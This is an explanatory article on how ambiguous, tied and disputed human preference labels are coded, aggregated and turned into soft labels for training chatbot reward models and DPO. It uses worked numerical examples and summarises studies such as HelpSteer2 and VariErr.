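To find out what leads to draws, the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They were less likely on the most subjective questions, perhaps because people react more strongly to creative writing. The gap between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered, and only the most unevenly matched tenth of pairs had slightly fewer draws.

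This is a good reason not to treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good. It is a weaker objection to training a reward model on 50/50 labels, because a reward model scores individual responses. If both chatbots correctly name the capital of France, their answers are about equally good, and a score gap of zero is right for that pair. But the reward model could generalise badly from such pairs. If a playful chatbot and a plain one tie on a thousand easy questions, the reward model could learn that playfulness makes no difference, and apply this to questions where it matters a great deal.

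Tang and colleagues' data also don't distinguish ties from confusion, because voters in these contests could choose only the left answer, the right answer or a draw. A voter who had no idea which answer was better had no accurate option.

### Incomparable as an answer of its own

An annotator can understand both responses and still be unable to rank them, because each is better in a different way. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) therefore offer four answers in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*: A is better, B is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They note that standard practice discards the incomparable pairs, although these pairs show where people's goals conflict.

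Their model gives each response several rewards, one for each quality that matters. Take two qualities, humour and completeness, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be A's lead over B on each. Each answer gets a score:

- A is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- B is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants α and β set how readily the annotator chooses "equivalent" and "incomparable", and γ sets how much a conflict between the qualities raises the probability of "incomparable".

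Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If the playful reply scores 3 higher than the other on humour and 3 lower on completeness, the annotator answers "incomparable" with probability 70%, "equivalent" with 14%, and each of the two preferences with 8%. If the replies match on both qualities, "equivalent" is the most likely answer at 35%, and each of the other three has a probability of about 22%. A reward model that adds the two qualities into one number would predict a gap of zero in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

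With only one quality and no "incomparable" answer, the formula reduces to Roger Davidson's 1970 model of ties. Removing the "equivalent" answer too gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more qualities, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex loss for every answer. Any minimum of a convex loss is the best fit, but without convexity, training may stop at a minimum that fits poorly. Even unlimited data would not fully reveal the separate rewards, though their sum can always be recovered. With two qualities, the answers don't show which reward belongs to humour and which to completeness, or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well.

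Drago and colleagues illustrate the method only in a small grid world, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on people's judgements of text. They also assume that "incomparable" always reflects a conflict between qualities, setting aside cases where annotators cannot choose because information is missing or the request is ambiguous. If an annotator marked the carbonara and the vegan pasta as incomparable because the user had not mentioned their diet, the model would wrongly infer a conflict between two qualities of the recipes.

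### What fifty unknowns can hide

Much depends on how "unknown" answers are coded, as an invented example shows. Annotators compare a playful reply with a plain one 100 times. They prefer the playful reply 30 times and the plain one 20 times, and answer "unknown" 50 times. Assume for now that in every unknown case one reply is better for the user, but the annotator can't tell which.

If the developer drops the 50 unknowns, the playful reply wins 30 of the remaining 50 comparisons, or 60%. If the developer codes the unknowns as ties, each reply gets credit for 25 of them, and the playful reply ends up with 55 out of 100.

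Let a be the share of all comparisons in which annotators chose the playful reply, u the share of unknowns, and θ the share of unknowns in which the playful reply is really better. Then the true share is

p = a + uθ

The labels give a and u but contain no information about θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. All the data establish is that

a ≤ p ≤ a + u

Here the bounds are 30% and 80%. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for problems such as people not answering surveys.

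| Treatment of the 50 unknowns | Share for playful | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain is better in all of them | 30% | −0.85 |
| Code as ties | 55% | +0.20 |
| Drop | 60% | +0.41 |
| Playful is better in all of them | 80% | +1.39 |

The bounds are exactly u apart, however many comparisons the developer collects. Ten thousand comparisons with the same proportions would shrink the sampling error but still leave a range of 30% to 80%. Without assuming anything about the unknowns, the developer can be sure which reply is better only if one reply's lead is larger than the number of unknowns. Here the lead is 10 and there are 50 unknowns, so the developer can't be sure.

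A developer who drops the unanswered comparisons is assuming θ = 0.6, the same split as among the answered ones, while one who codes them as ties is assuming θ = 0.5. The playful reply is better overall as long as θ is above 0.4, so a developer can ask whether a lower value is plausible. If the developer is confident that θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the range narrows to 45–65%.

Coding unknowns as ties can change a ranking, although it looks cautious. It moves every result towards 50% and, like random labelling errors, can't reverse the result that dropping the unknowns would give. But it moves a result further when more of the comparisons are unknown. Suppose a developer compares two styles with the same plain reply. Annotators mark 70% of the comparisons for a dry, ironic style as unknown, and it wins 80% of the rest. For a chatty style, they mark only 10% as unknown, and it wins 65% of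 the rest. If the developer drops the unknowns, the ironic style ranks higher. If the unknowns become ties, the ironic style gets 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59% and the chatty style gets 63.5%. The ironic style then gets the lower reward only because annotators found it harder to judge.

### When dropping is harmless

Dropping unknowns gives the right answer if, for each kind of comparison, the unknown cases would have split in the same way as the answered ones. Statisticians call such labels "missing at random", though the share of unknowns can differ between kinds of comparison. Annotators could skip half of the playful replies and hardly any plain ones without biasing the result, as long as the decision to skip a playful reply doesn't depend on which response is better. The developer would have fewer labels for playful text. A flexible reward model with plenty of data could still fit those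 labels correctly, while a more limited one might lose accuracy on playful text in order to fit everything else.

The condition would hold if annotators skipped comparisons because they had run out of time, but it fails if the reason for skipping is connected to the answer. Suppose the plain reply is better in 70 of the 100 comparisons because the joke in the playful one falls flat. In 50 of those 70, the annotator suspects they have missed something clever and answers "unknown". The remaining labels are 30 for playful and 20 for plain, as in the example. Dropping the unknowns would then train the reward model to prefer the playful style, even though its jokes fall flat in most of the comparisons.

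The developer can't tell from the labels alone which of these has happened, since both produce the same 30, 20 and 50. That requires outside evidence, such as users' answers about what they wanted.

Dropping causes a different problem when annotators mark every comparison of a certain kind as unknown, perhaps because the guidelines tell them to do so for all vague or joking text. Suppose they still rank playful replies against each other and plain replies against each other, but never one kind against the other. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, shifting the reward of every playful reply by the same amount changes none of its predictions for these pairs. The data therefore fit equally well whether playful replies score far above plain ones or far below. Regularisation and whatever else the network has learned will determine the gap. If annotators liked short answers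 elsewhere and jokes tend to be short, playful replies may get a high reward just because they are short.

This kind of extrapolation is risky because if the reward model overrates playful text, the chat model will write more of it. Coding the unknowns as ties would prevent this by pulling the rewards for playful and plain replies towards each other, but without any evidence that the replies are equally good.

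Lee and colleagues' "skip" teacher leaves a similar gap. It never ranks two poor clips, so the learner has to infer from other comparisons which kind of failure is worse. Training still worked, probably because the robot kept improving and ranking poor behaviour became less necessary. But a chatbot's users will keep making jokes and vague requests however good the chatbot gets.

### The case for an unknown option

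Making annotators choose every time hides the unclear cases without resolving them. If annotators guess at random in the 50 unclear cases, the playful reply gets about 55%, the same as if they had declared ties. But people who are unsure may fall back on a habit, such as picking the more serious reply. If they all did so, the playful reply would get 30%, and the data would look like 100 confident judgements. Unknown labels show which judgements are missing, so a developer can later turn them into ties, drop them or send them to someone else. Forced choices don't allow this, because the developer can't tell which ones were guesses.

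The main objection to "unknown" is that an annotator who is tired or in a hurry can use it to avoid making a judgement. This is presumably why Christiano and colleagues discouraged "can't tell" for the Atari games. InstructGPT's contractors could similarly avoid judging a very unclear input by skipping it.

Developers can discourage annotators from overusing "unknown" without banning it. Mohammad and colleagues mixed in questions to which they already knew the answers, about 5% of the total, and stopped using workers whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. A developer could include some clear comparisons that nobody should mark "unknown", along with some vague enough that everybody should. Tracking how often each annotator chooses "unknown", and for which kinds of text, would also help. Frequent use by all annotators on ironic replies suggests a gap in the guidelines, while frequent use by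 one annotator on every kind of text suggests a problem with that annotator.

The most useful addition is probably a follow-up question. An annotator who chooses "unknown" for a comparison could pick one of four reasons:

- The responses are equally good.
- Each is better in a different way.
- I can't tell what the user wanted.
- I don't understand one of the responses.

A 50/50 label is justified only when the annotator judges the two responses equally good. When each response is better in a different way, the developer can keep the pair, mark it as incomparable, and ask about each quality separately. When it's unclear what the user wanted, the annotator needs to see more of the conversation or get an answer from the user. When the annotator doesn't understand a response, the developer can ask someone else, who might. Annotators labelling single comments need a similar question, which asks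 whether the user sounds lukewarm or the user's opinion is unclear.

The extra click takes a few seconds and can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose that of the 50 unknowns, annotators mark 15 as equally good and 10 as pairs where each reply is better in a different way. In another 20 they can't tell what the user wanted, and in 5 they don't understand the joke. If we drop the 10 incomparable pairs and count each tie as half a win, the playful reply has 37.5 wins out of 90 comparisons, with 25 still unknown. The possible range shrinks from 30–80% to 42–69%.

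Suppose the developer gives those 25 to annotators who can see the whole conversation. They decide 20 of them, 8 for the playful reply and 12 for the plain one. The playful reply now has 45.5 out of 90, with 5 of those 90 still unknown, so its share lies between 51% and 56%. Dropping all 50 at the start would have put it at 60%. The playful reply is still ahead, but by so little that the developer would need more than 100 comparisons to rule out chance.

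## Reducing annotators' disagreement to one label

Sending a hard comparison to more annotators often produces conflicting labels. Most pipelines then combine these into one label, a step known as aggregation. Different aggregation procedures can produce very different fitted rewards from the same votes.

### From five votes to one label

Suppose five annotators compare the sarcastic reply about the public password spreadsheet with a plain warning. Three prefer the sarcastic reply and two prefer the warning. A majority vote records μ = 1 for the sarcastic reply, as if all five had preferred it. Averaging records μ = 0.6. A rule that keeps only unanimous items discards the comparison. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label gives μ = 1 with probability 0.6 and μ = 0 otherwise.

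The effect on the reward shows up over many similar comparisons. Say each annotator independently prefers response A with probability 0.6, and the reward model fits a single gap to all the comparisons. Averaging and taking one annotator both give the gap calculated earlier, log 1.5 or 0.41. A majority of five favours A whenever it gets three, four or five votes, which happens with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

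The best gap for these labels is log(0.683 / 0.317), or 0.77, nearly double the original.

Unanimity exaggerates more. All n annotators choose A with probability pⁿ and B with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the gap fitted to the surviving comparisons is

log(pⁿ / (1 − p)ⁿ) = n log(p / (1 − p))

With five annotators it is five times too large, and the rule throws away more than nine comparisons in ten.

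| Procedure, with p = 0.6 | Comparisons kept | Labels favouring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator, or the average | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Majority of eleven | 100% | 75% | 1.12 |
| Unanimous five | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

Trained reward models show a similar pattern. On one dataset in *Diverging Preferences*, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of winning where annotators largely agreed, compared with 67% for a model trained on every label. Where most annotators had declared a tie, the averages were 66% and 58%.

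### How HelpSteer2 filters for agreement

Real projects mix these procedures. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia built a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses for training reward models. At least three annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than two points, two more annotators scored it, and the researchers kept only the three scores closest together. If those three still differed by more than two points, the researchers dropped the sample, which removed about 10% of the data. Across all stages of checking, the researchers and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

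Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the last filter. Some of the rise came from better guidelines, which clarified, for instance, how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Part of it came from discarding the scores that disagreed most, which raises kappa whether or not those scores were mistakes. The contractor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, which excludes careful annotators with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

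Keeping only the three closest scores can make the result depend on one annotator. Suppose the first four annotators give the password joke 4, 4, 0 and 0. If the fifth gives it 3, the three closest scores are 4, 4 and 3, which average 3.67. If the fifth gives it 0, the three closest scores are all 0. The average of all five scores would change only from 2.2 to 1.6. In both cases, the scores that are kept show close agreement, even though the annotators were split on the reply.

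Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of taste, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a test for reward models, after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% after training on the previous version of the dataset, which had one annotator per response. The newer dataset also had better responses, so the filter does not explain the whole gain. RewardBench also has one correct winner for every pair, so it doesn't measure whether a model recognises that a reply divides people.

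*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar filter on direct comparisons, which annotators score from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers average the three closest scores, round the result, and exclude pairs that round to zero from reward-model training. For example, two mild votes for one reply and one mild vote for the other average to a third, which rounds to zero, so the pair is excluded. A majority vote would have labelled the first reply as better. The reward model doesn't learn from either procedure that the two replies are close.

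### Disagreement about meaning, about value and from error

If five annotators each have a 60% chance of choosing a label, independently of one another, the majority will choose it 68% of the time. This looks like a distortion if 60% is the share of people who like a joke, but an improvement if the label is the one correct answer. A developer therefore has to know what the annotators disagree about before deciding whether to use majority voting.

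*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience. Misread irony doesn't fit either category well. An annotator who takes the ten-page comment for praise may be attentive, have clear guidelines and hold no unusual views, yet still misunderstand the writer. Separating disagreement about meaning, which has a right answer, from disagreement about value, which may not have one, would therefore help. Plain errors, such as clicking the wrong button, can occur with either kind.

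Voting makes sense for the ten-page comment if annotators can see the conversation, because it helps only when each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. If each annotator recognises a deadpan complaint 40% of the time, a majority of five recognises it only 32% of the time. Hiring more annotators would then make the label less accurate while making it appear better supported. Showing annotators the user's earlier messages would help more.

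When annotators guess at the meaning of a vague comment such as "Hm, interesting.", a majority vote only makes their guesses look more certain. The comment should be labelled "unknown", or the user should be asked what they meant.

All five annotators may understand the password joke perfectly, with three enjoying it and two finding it rude. In that case, their votes are a small sample of how people react, and the developer should want to know the proportion. But the same split could arise because one of the two who disliked the joke mistook it for real advice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, acknowledges that a two-to-one split may mean that one annotator misread the post. Its results suggest that majority labels make a classifier overconfident on such posts. The study covers one dataset and one family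 of models, and only hypothesizes that the finding extends to reward models.

The opposite danger is mistaking unreliable answers for a diversity of values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared the majority labels on harmfulness from all its annotators with those from smaller groups. The label flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent annotators voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Some labels would flip by chance in any smaller group, so these counts are better evidence that narrow majorities are easily overturned than that inconsistent annotators caused the flips.

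Picking one winning response can also make people look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses were acceptable. Three people judged the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. For example, people could reasonably accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

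When Chua and colleagues selected one winner per prompt, response A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, but majorities had accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Ties, which are common with three votes, may partly explain the difference. B had slightly more support than A but won far less often, as would happen if ties went to the response listed first. The researchers trained no reward model, but such a model can give two good answers the same score. It could learn to do so from their acceptability judgements, but hardly from a list of winners.

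### Asking annotators whether they stand by their labels

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement still need to remove annotation errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for publishing every annotator's preference labels, admits that distinguishing errors from real disagreement "remains a practical challenge". In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a method in which annotators give reasons for their labels and later judge whether those reasons still make sense.

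Weber-Genzel and colleagues studied label errors in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give a pair several labels, but had to explain each in a sentence. At least a month later, each annotator read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

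In one pair, the text says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second statement says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents is not $5. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, perhaps after reading a colleague's point that the text gives no maximum price. The label therefore counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators still accepted it.

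Of the 878 distinct labels, 129 (15%) were errors by this definition. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that most of the other annotators accepted, 1.28 labels per item remained and alpha was 0.69. Many items still had more than one label that somebody was prepared to defend, which is more informative than the higher alpha because discarding rejected labels is bound to raise agreement.

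A majority vote on the same data would discard defensible labels along with errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few annotators had chosen them, and 42 of the top 100 were errors. That is far above the average error rate, but deleting all 100 would have removed more defensible labels than mistaken ones. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements of the explanations put slightly more errors in the top 100, at 47. Ranking by the judgements of GPT-4, which also saw the explanations, put 46 there.

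The method is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which adds up to nearly 20 minutes of work per item. A developer could use it on a sample of disputed comparisons but hardly on a whole dataset. The researchers tried it only on this task and say they can't be sure it works on others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since used their data to estimate statistically how difficult each item is and how annotators consistently differ, which could help distinguish an occasional mistake from a regular tendency.

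The method should work well on the ten-page comment. An annotator who wrote "the user is thanking the chatbot" would probably withdraw that after reading a colleague's note that the user had twice asked for something shorter. An annotator who wrote "this mocks the user" about the password joke would probably stand by it, and the developer would know that the objection was sincere. "Hm, interesting." is harder because everyone might agree that "sounds curious" and "sounds doubtful" both make sense. Both labels would then survive, as they would in a real difference of taste, so the second round would also need to ask whether the text gives enough evidence to choose.

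### Five ways of combining the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of these procedures on trained chat models. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five responses to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the responses so that some would be offensive. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 items, or about three per item. Raters used a five-point agreement scale, and the definition of toxicity covered rudeness, disrespect, threats and attacks on groups.

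The researchers combined these ratings in five ways. They used each resulting dataset to train seven chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score after training, pooled over all seven models.

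| Procedure | Treatment of an item's ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Keep each one separately | −0.242 |
| Average | Take the mean and round it to a point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | Take the most frequent rating, breaking ties at random | −0.158 |
| One rater | Keep a single person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Keep the item only if all raters agree | −0.039 |

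Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the procedures also leave very different amounts of data. Keeping everything leaves 5,475 ratings, one label per item leaves 1,761, and full consensus leaves only about 260 because raters disagreed on about 85% of items. A model trained on a twentieth of the ratings would probably improve less, however good those ratings were. The researchers equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but these five procedures inherently keep different amounts.

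Comparing averaging with majority voting is cleaner because both produce one label for every item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting did, and the amount of data can't explain the difference.

But the reason may have little to do with minority views. Suppose three people rate a response 1, 3 and 4. No rating repeats, so the majority procedure picks one at random, while the average rounds to 3. If raters chose independently and every rating were equally likely, all three would differ 48% of the time. Real ratings cluster more than that, but whenever such ties occur, a majority vote uses only one rater's label, which would explain why those two procedures had such similar results. An average makes better use of an ordered scale, but it also discards the disagreement, since a 3 can come from three neutral raters or from a 1, a 3 and a 5. Keeping every rating separately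 did only slightly better than averaging, despite supplying three times as many labels.

A median would be a useful addition to the experiment. Like an average, it produces one label per item and uses the order of the scale, but extreme ratings affect it less. If it performed as well as the average, the advantage over majority voting would probably come from handling ties better.

The experiment measured toxicity, which also limits what it can establish about annotators' preferences. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, so its scores are a reasonable guide to toxicity, but a less toxic model doesn't necessarily reflect the raters' views more faithfully. Men in the study rated responses as less toxic than women did, and a model that avoided everything any rater disliked would score very well while disregarding the raters who saw no problem.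 To measure fidelity, the researchers could have held back some people's ratings and checked which procedure predicted them best.

### When one label is the better choice

A chatbot has to reply to the user with the spreadsheet, and its developer may want one policy for all such replies. If that policy forbids mocking users, an annotator who rewards the joke has misapplied it, and the developer should train the reward model on one corrected label. This is the prescriptive approach described earlier. Without such a rule, the developer still needs one policy but not necessarily one hard label per item. The developer can fit the reward model to a 60–40 split, train the chat model on that reward, and decide later whether a joke that annoys two users in five is acceptable.

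Annotator mistakes are a stronger reason to combine labels. If annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A reward model should not learn wrong clicks as though they were a minority's taste. On comparisons with a clear answer, such as which of two sums is correct, voting removes most errors without losing useful information.

Repeated labels are also expensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of one annotated comparison at $0.10 to $0.70. Labelling 100,000 comparisons once would cost $10,000 to $70,000, and having five people label each would cost up to $350,000. *Minority Reports* (2025) found that stopping repeat labels early could cut costs by 35% while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This saves money by skipping votes that would rarely change the majority label, but a developer needs those votes to distinguish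 a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to label more items than to collect more labels per item. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used three datasets of labelled emotions, a second extra label on an item improved predictions about a third as much as the first. Spreading the budget over more items did better at all 15 budget levels, significantly so at 14. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

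*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for experiments that test whether one model is better than another. In its simulations, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make the results more reproducible than spreading the same total number of ratings over more items. So the best allocation depends on what the labels are for and how the developer measures success.

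Using one annotator per comparison keeps the reward model's expected reward gap at 0.41, whereas taking the majority of five would inflate it to 0.77. It also lets the same money cover five times as many comparisons. But single labels can't show which comparisons divide people. A developer could compromise cheaply by collecting one label for most comparisons and several, with reasons, for a random sample, to find out how much of the disagreement comes from misreading, taste or carelessness.

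## Training on soft labels

A developer who has five labels for one comparison can train on each one separately. For a Bradley–Terry reward model, this gives the same result as training on one soft label that records the proportion of annotators who preferred each response.

### Why keeping every label is soft-label training

Suppose n annotators compare responses A and B, and k of them choose A. Each vote for A adds −log σ(g) to the loss, where g is the reward gap, and each vote for B adds −log(1 − σ(g)). The total is

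−k log σ(g) − (n − k) log(1 − σ(g))

If μ = k/n is the share who chose A, this equals

n × [−μ log σ(g) − (1 − μ) log(1 − σ(g))]

The expression in brackets is the loss for the soft label μ. Multiplying it by n doesn't change where its minimum is, so three votes for the password joke and two for the plain warning give the same gap of 0.41 as a single label of 0.6.

The two methods weight comparisons differently when some have more annotators than others. Keeping every label gives a comparison with five votes five times the weight of a comparison with one, while using a single soft label for each gives them equal weight. Projects often send disputed items to extra annotators, as HelpSteer2 did, and keeping every label then gives the most weight to the text that people found hardest to judge.

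Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that hard votes, ties recorded as 0.5 and finer grades such as "slightly better" all have the same expected loss, provided that they average out to the true preference probability. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, a two-way choice produces a 1 in 80% of cases and a 0 in the rest. A scale with a tie could produce a 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. Both average 0.8, but the scale with a tie has a variance of 0.06 rather than 0.16, so it needs fewer labels for an equally precise estimate. In the paper's experiments, finer grades led to more accurate reward models.

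If a literal labelling rule leads every annotator to read ironic complaints as praise, the average label won't match the users' approval rate, and using soft labels won't fix that.

Another option is to draw one of the annotators' votes at random each time training passes over an item. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this also has the same expected loss as a soft label. They tested it on 10,000 photographs that many people had classified. Soft labels scored 0.510 at predicting the spread of votes, random votes 0.505 and majority labels 0.728, where lower is better. The advantage of soft labels over majority labels was mostly in the predicted probabilities, since accuracy in naming the subject was about 87% for soft labels and random votes and 86% for majority labels.

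Keeping the same vote throughout training is riskier. When the researchers drew new votes only every 50 passes, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669, probably because the network had time to memorise accidental votes. This limits the case for using one annotator per comparison, because although the expected gap is right, the reward model needs enough similar comparisons to average out accidental votes.

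### Where soft labels come from

The usual method is to divide the votes for each label by the total. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also describes applying a softmax to the vote counts. If k of n annotators prefer A, this gives A the probability exp(k) / (exp(k) + exp(n − k)). A reward model fitted to that label has a reward gap between the two responses equal to the difference in votes. A 3–2 split gives a gap of 1, and a 30–20 split gives a gap of 10, although the annotators are just as divided. The softmax is therefore a poor choice if the label should record the share of people who prefer each response.

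When a small group agrees, as with five votes out of five, the plain proportion gives μ = 1, for which the loss has no minimum. *VPO* (2024) replaces the proportion with a Bayesian estimate. If every preference probability is equally likely at the outset, the estimate for k votes out of n is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Five out of five becomes 6/7, with a reward gap of 1.79, and three out of five becomes 4/7, with a gap of 0.29.

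Developers can also ask annotators how sure they are. In *SCRum-9*, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025) did this for 7,516 replies, in nine languages, to tweets about rumours. Annotators labelled each reply as confirming, rejecting, questioning or merely commenting on the tweet, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they chose 3 or lower, they also had to give a second-choice label or say that they were "highly uncertain". They gave a second answer for 26% of their annotations.

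Li and colleagues combine annotators' labels, confidence scores and second choices in eight ways. Three produce hard labels by majority vote, with or without the confidence scores and second choices. Three produce soft labels from the same inputs. The last two estimate annotators' error rates or adjust for differences in how they use the rating scale, since one person may give a 4 where another would give a 2.

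Annotators' average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 when the researchers counted only first choices and 0.60 when they also included confidence and second choices. Some of that rise comes from the way agreement is calculated. If one annotator puts 70% on "rejecting" and 30% on "commenting", and another does the reverse, their first choices have an agreement of 0, but their soft labels have an agreement of 0.72 by Li and colleagues' measure.

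Confidence scores are especially useful here because Li and colleagues asked for a third annotator only when the first two disagreed. If people were split 60–40 between two labels for a reply, the first two annotators would agree 52% of the time, and in those cases a simple count would give a unanimous label. If both had low confidence, the soft label could still show that the reply was a close call.

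The "highly uncertain" option is the weak point because it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other labels. An annotator who can't tell what "Hm, interesting." means would then supply evidence for every answer, as happens when a developer codes an unknown as a tie. Li and colleagues used the dataset only to evaluate models, so it can't show whether training on these soft labels helps. Wu and colleagues did train on such labels in a 2023 experiment cited in *RA-DPO* (2026). They combined confidence, second choices and disagreement, and reported gains over hard labels on both of their datasets, one of which recorded the stance of tweets about Covid vaccines.

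Annotators comparing chatbot responses often say how much better one response is, but developers don't always use this information. According to Liu and colleagues, the team behind Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then treated the top two as identical and discarded the others. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, so that the grade converts directly into a soft label. Annotators would then have to estimate other people's preferences, which is harder than reporting their own.

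Without such an instruction, a grade isn't a probability. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked the grades in HelpSteer3. When the other annotators all favoured the same response, a held-out annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often when those annotators' preferences were strong than when they were weak. The grades carry some information, but too little to justify treating "much better" as near certainty.

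### Calculating a probability from error rates

When irony has a right reading, a developer who knows how often annotators misread it can calculate a soft label. For comments that use words of praise, let π again be the share that are ironic, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, if annotators call a comment ironic, the probability that it is ironic is

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

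If 5% of comments are ironic, and annotators flag 70% of ironic comments and 13% of sincere ones, as in iSarcasm, the probability that a flagged comment is ironic is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.1235), or 0.22. Its soft label for approval should therefore be 0.78. The label still favours the literal reading because, at this rate of irony, most flagged comments are sincere. If the annotators call the comment sincere, the probability of irony falls to 0.02.

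Counting every flagged comment as a complaint would give about three times the true number, whereas the soft labels add up to the right total.

The result depends heavily on π:

| Share of the praise that is ironic | Probability of irony if annotators call it ironic | Probability of irony if they call it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 16% | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.26 |

Using one average irony rate for every kind of response would be a mistake. Suppose half of the praise for long-winded answers is ironic, but the developer assumes 5%, the average for all answers. If annotators flag 41.5% of the comments on long-winded answers, the soft labels imply that about 10% of that praise is ironic, rather than 50%.

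The developer can avoid this by estimating π separately for each kind of response. Annotators flag a share F = πh + (1 − π)f of the comments, so

π = (F − f) / (h − f)

For the long-winded answers, this gives (0.415 − 0.13) / 0.57, or 50%. The estimate is less reliable when irony is rare, because a small error in f can then cancel out the effect of the real irony. If the true false-alarm rate were 10% and 5% of comments were ironic, annotators would flag 13% of comments, and a developer who assumed f = 0.13 would conclude that none were ironic.

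Often nobody knows h and f. The Dawid–Skene model, which *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* describes as highly popular, estimates each annotator's error rates from the annotators' agreement, much as the study of Canadian tweets did, and then calculates a probability for each label. It assumes that every item has one true label, which suits the ten-page comment but not the password joke, where the model would treat a minority's taste as error. In its standard form, it also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for irony because a deadpan remark can fool everyone.

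### Soft labels in preference optimisation

Researchers argued for soft labels in language tasks well before using them to train chatbots. In 2020, Uma and colleagues made a case for training directly on the distribution of annotators' labels. A year later, Fornaciari and colleagues trained networks to predict this distribution as a side task and found that doing so improved the networks' predictions of the usual single label.

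More recent work applies soft labels to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Ali and colleagues used. DPO replaces the reward model's score with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when training began. The gap g between two responses' values can then go into the same loss as before, with a soft label μ replacing the hard one.

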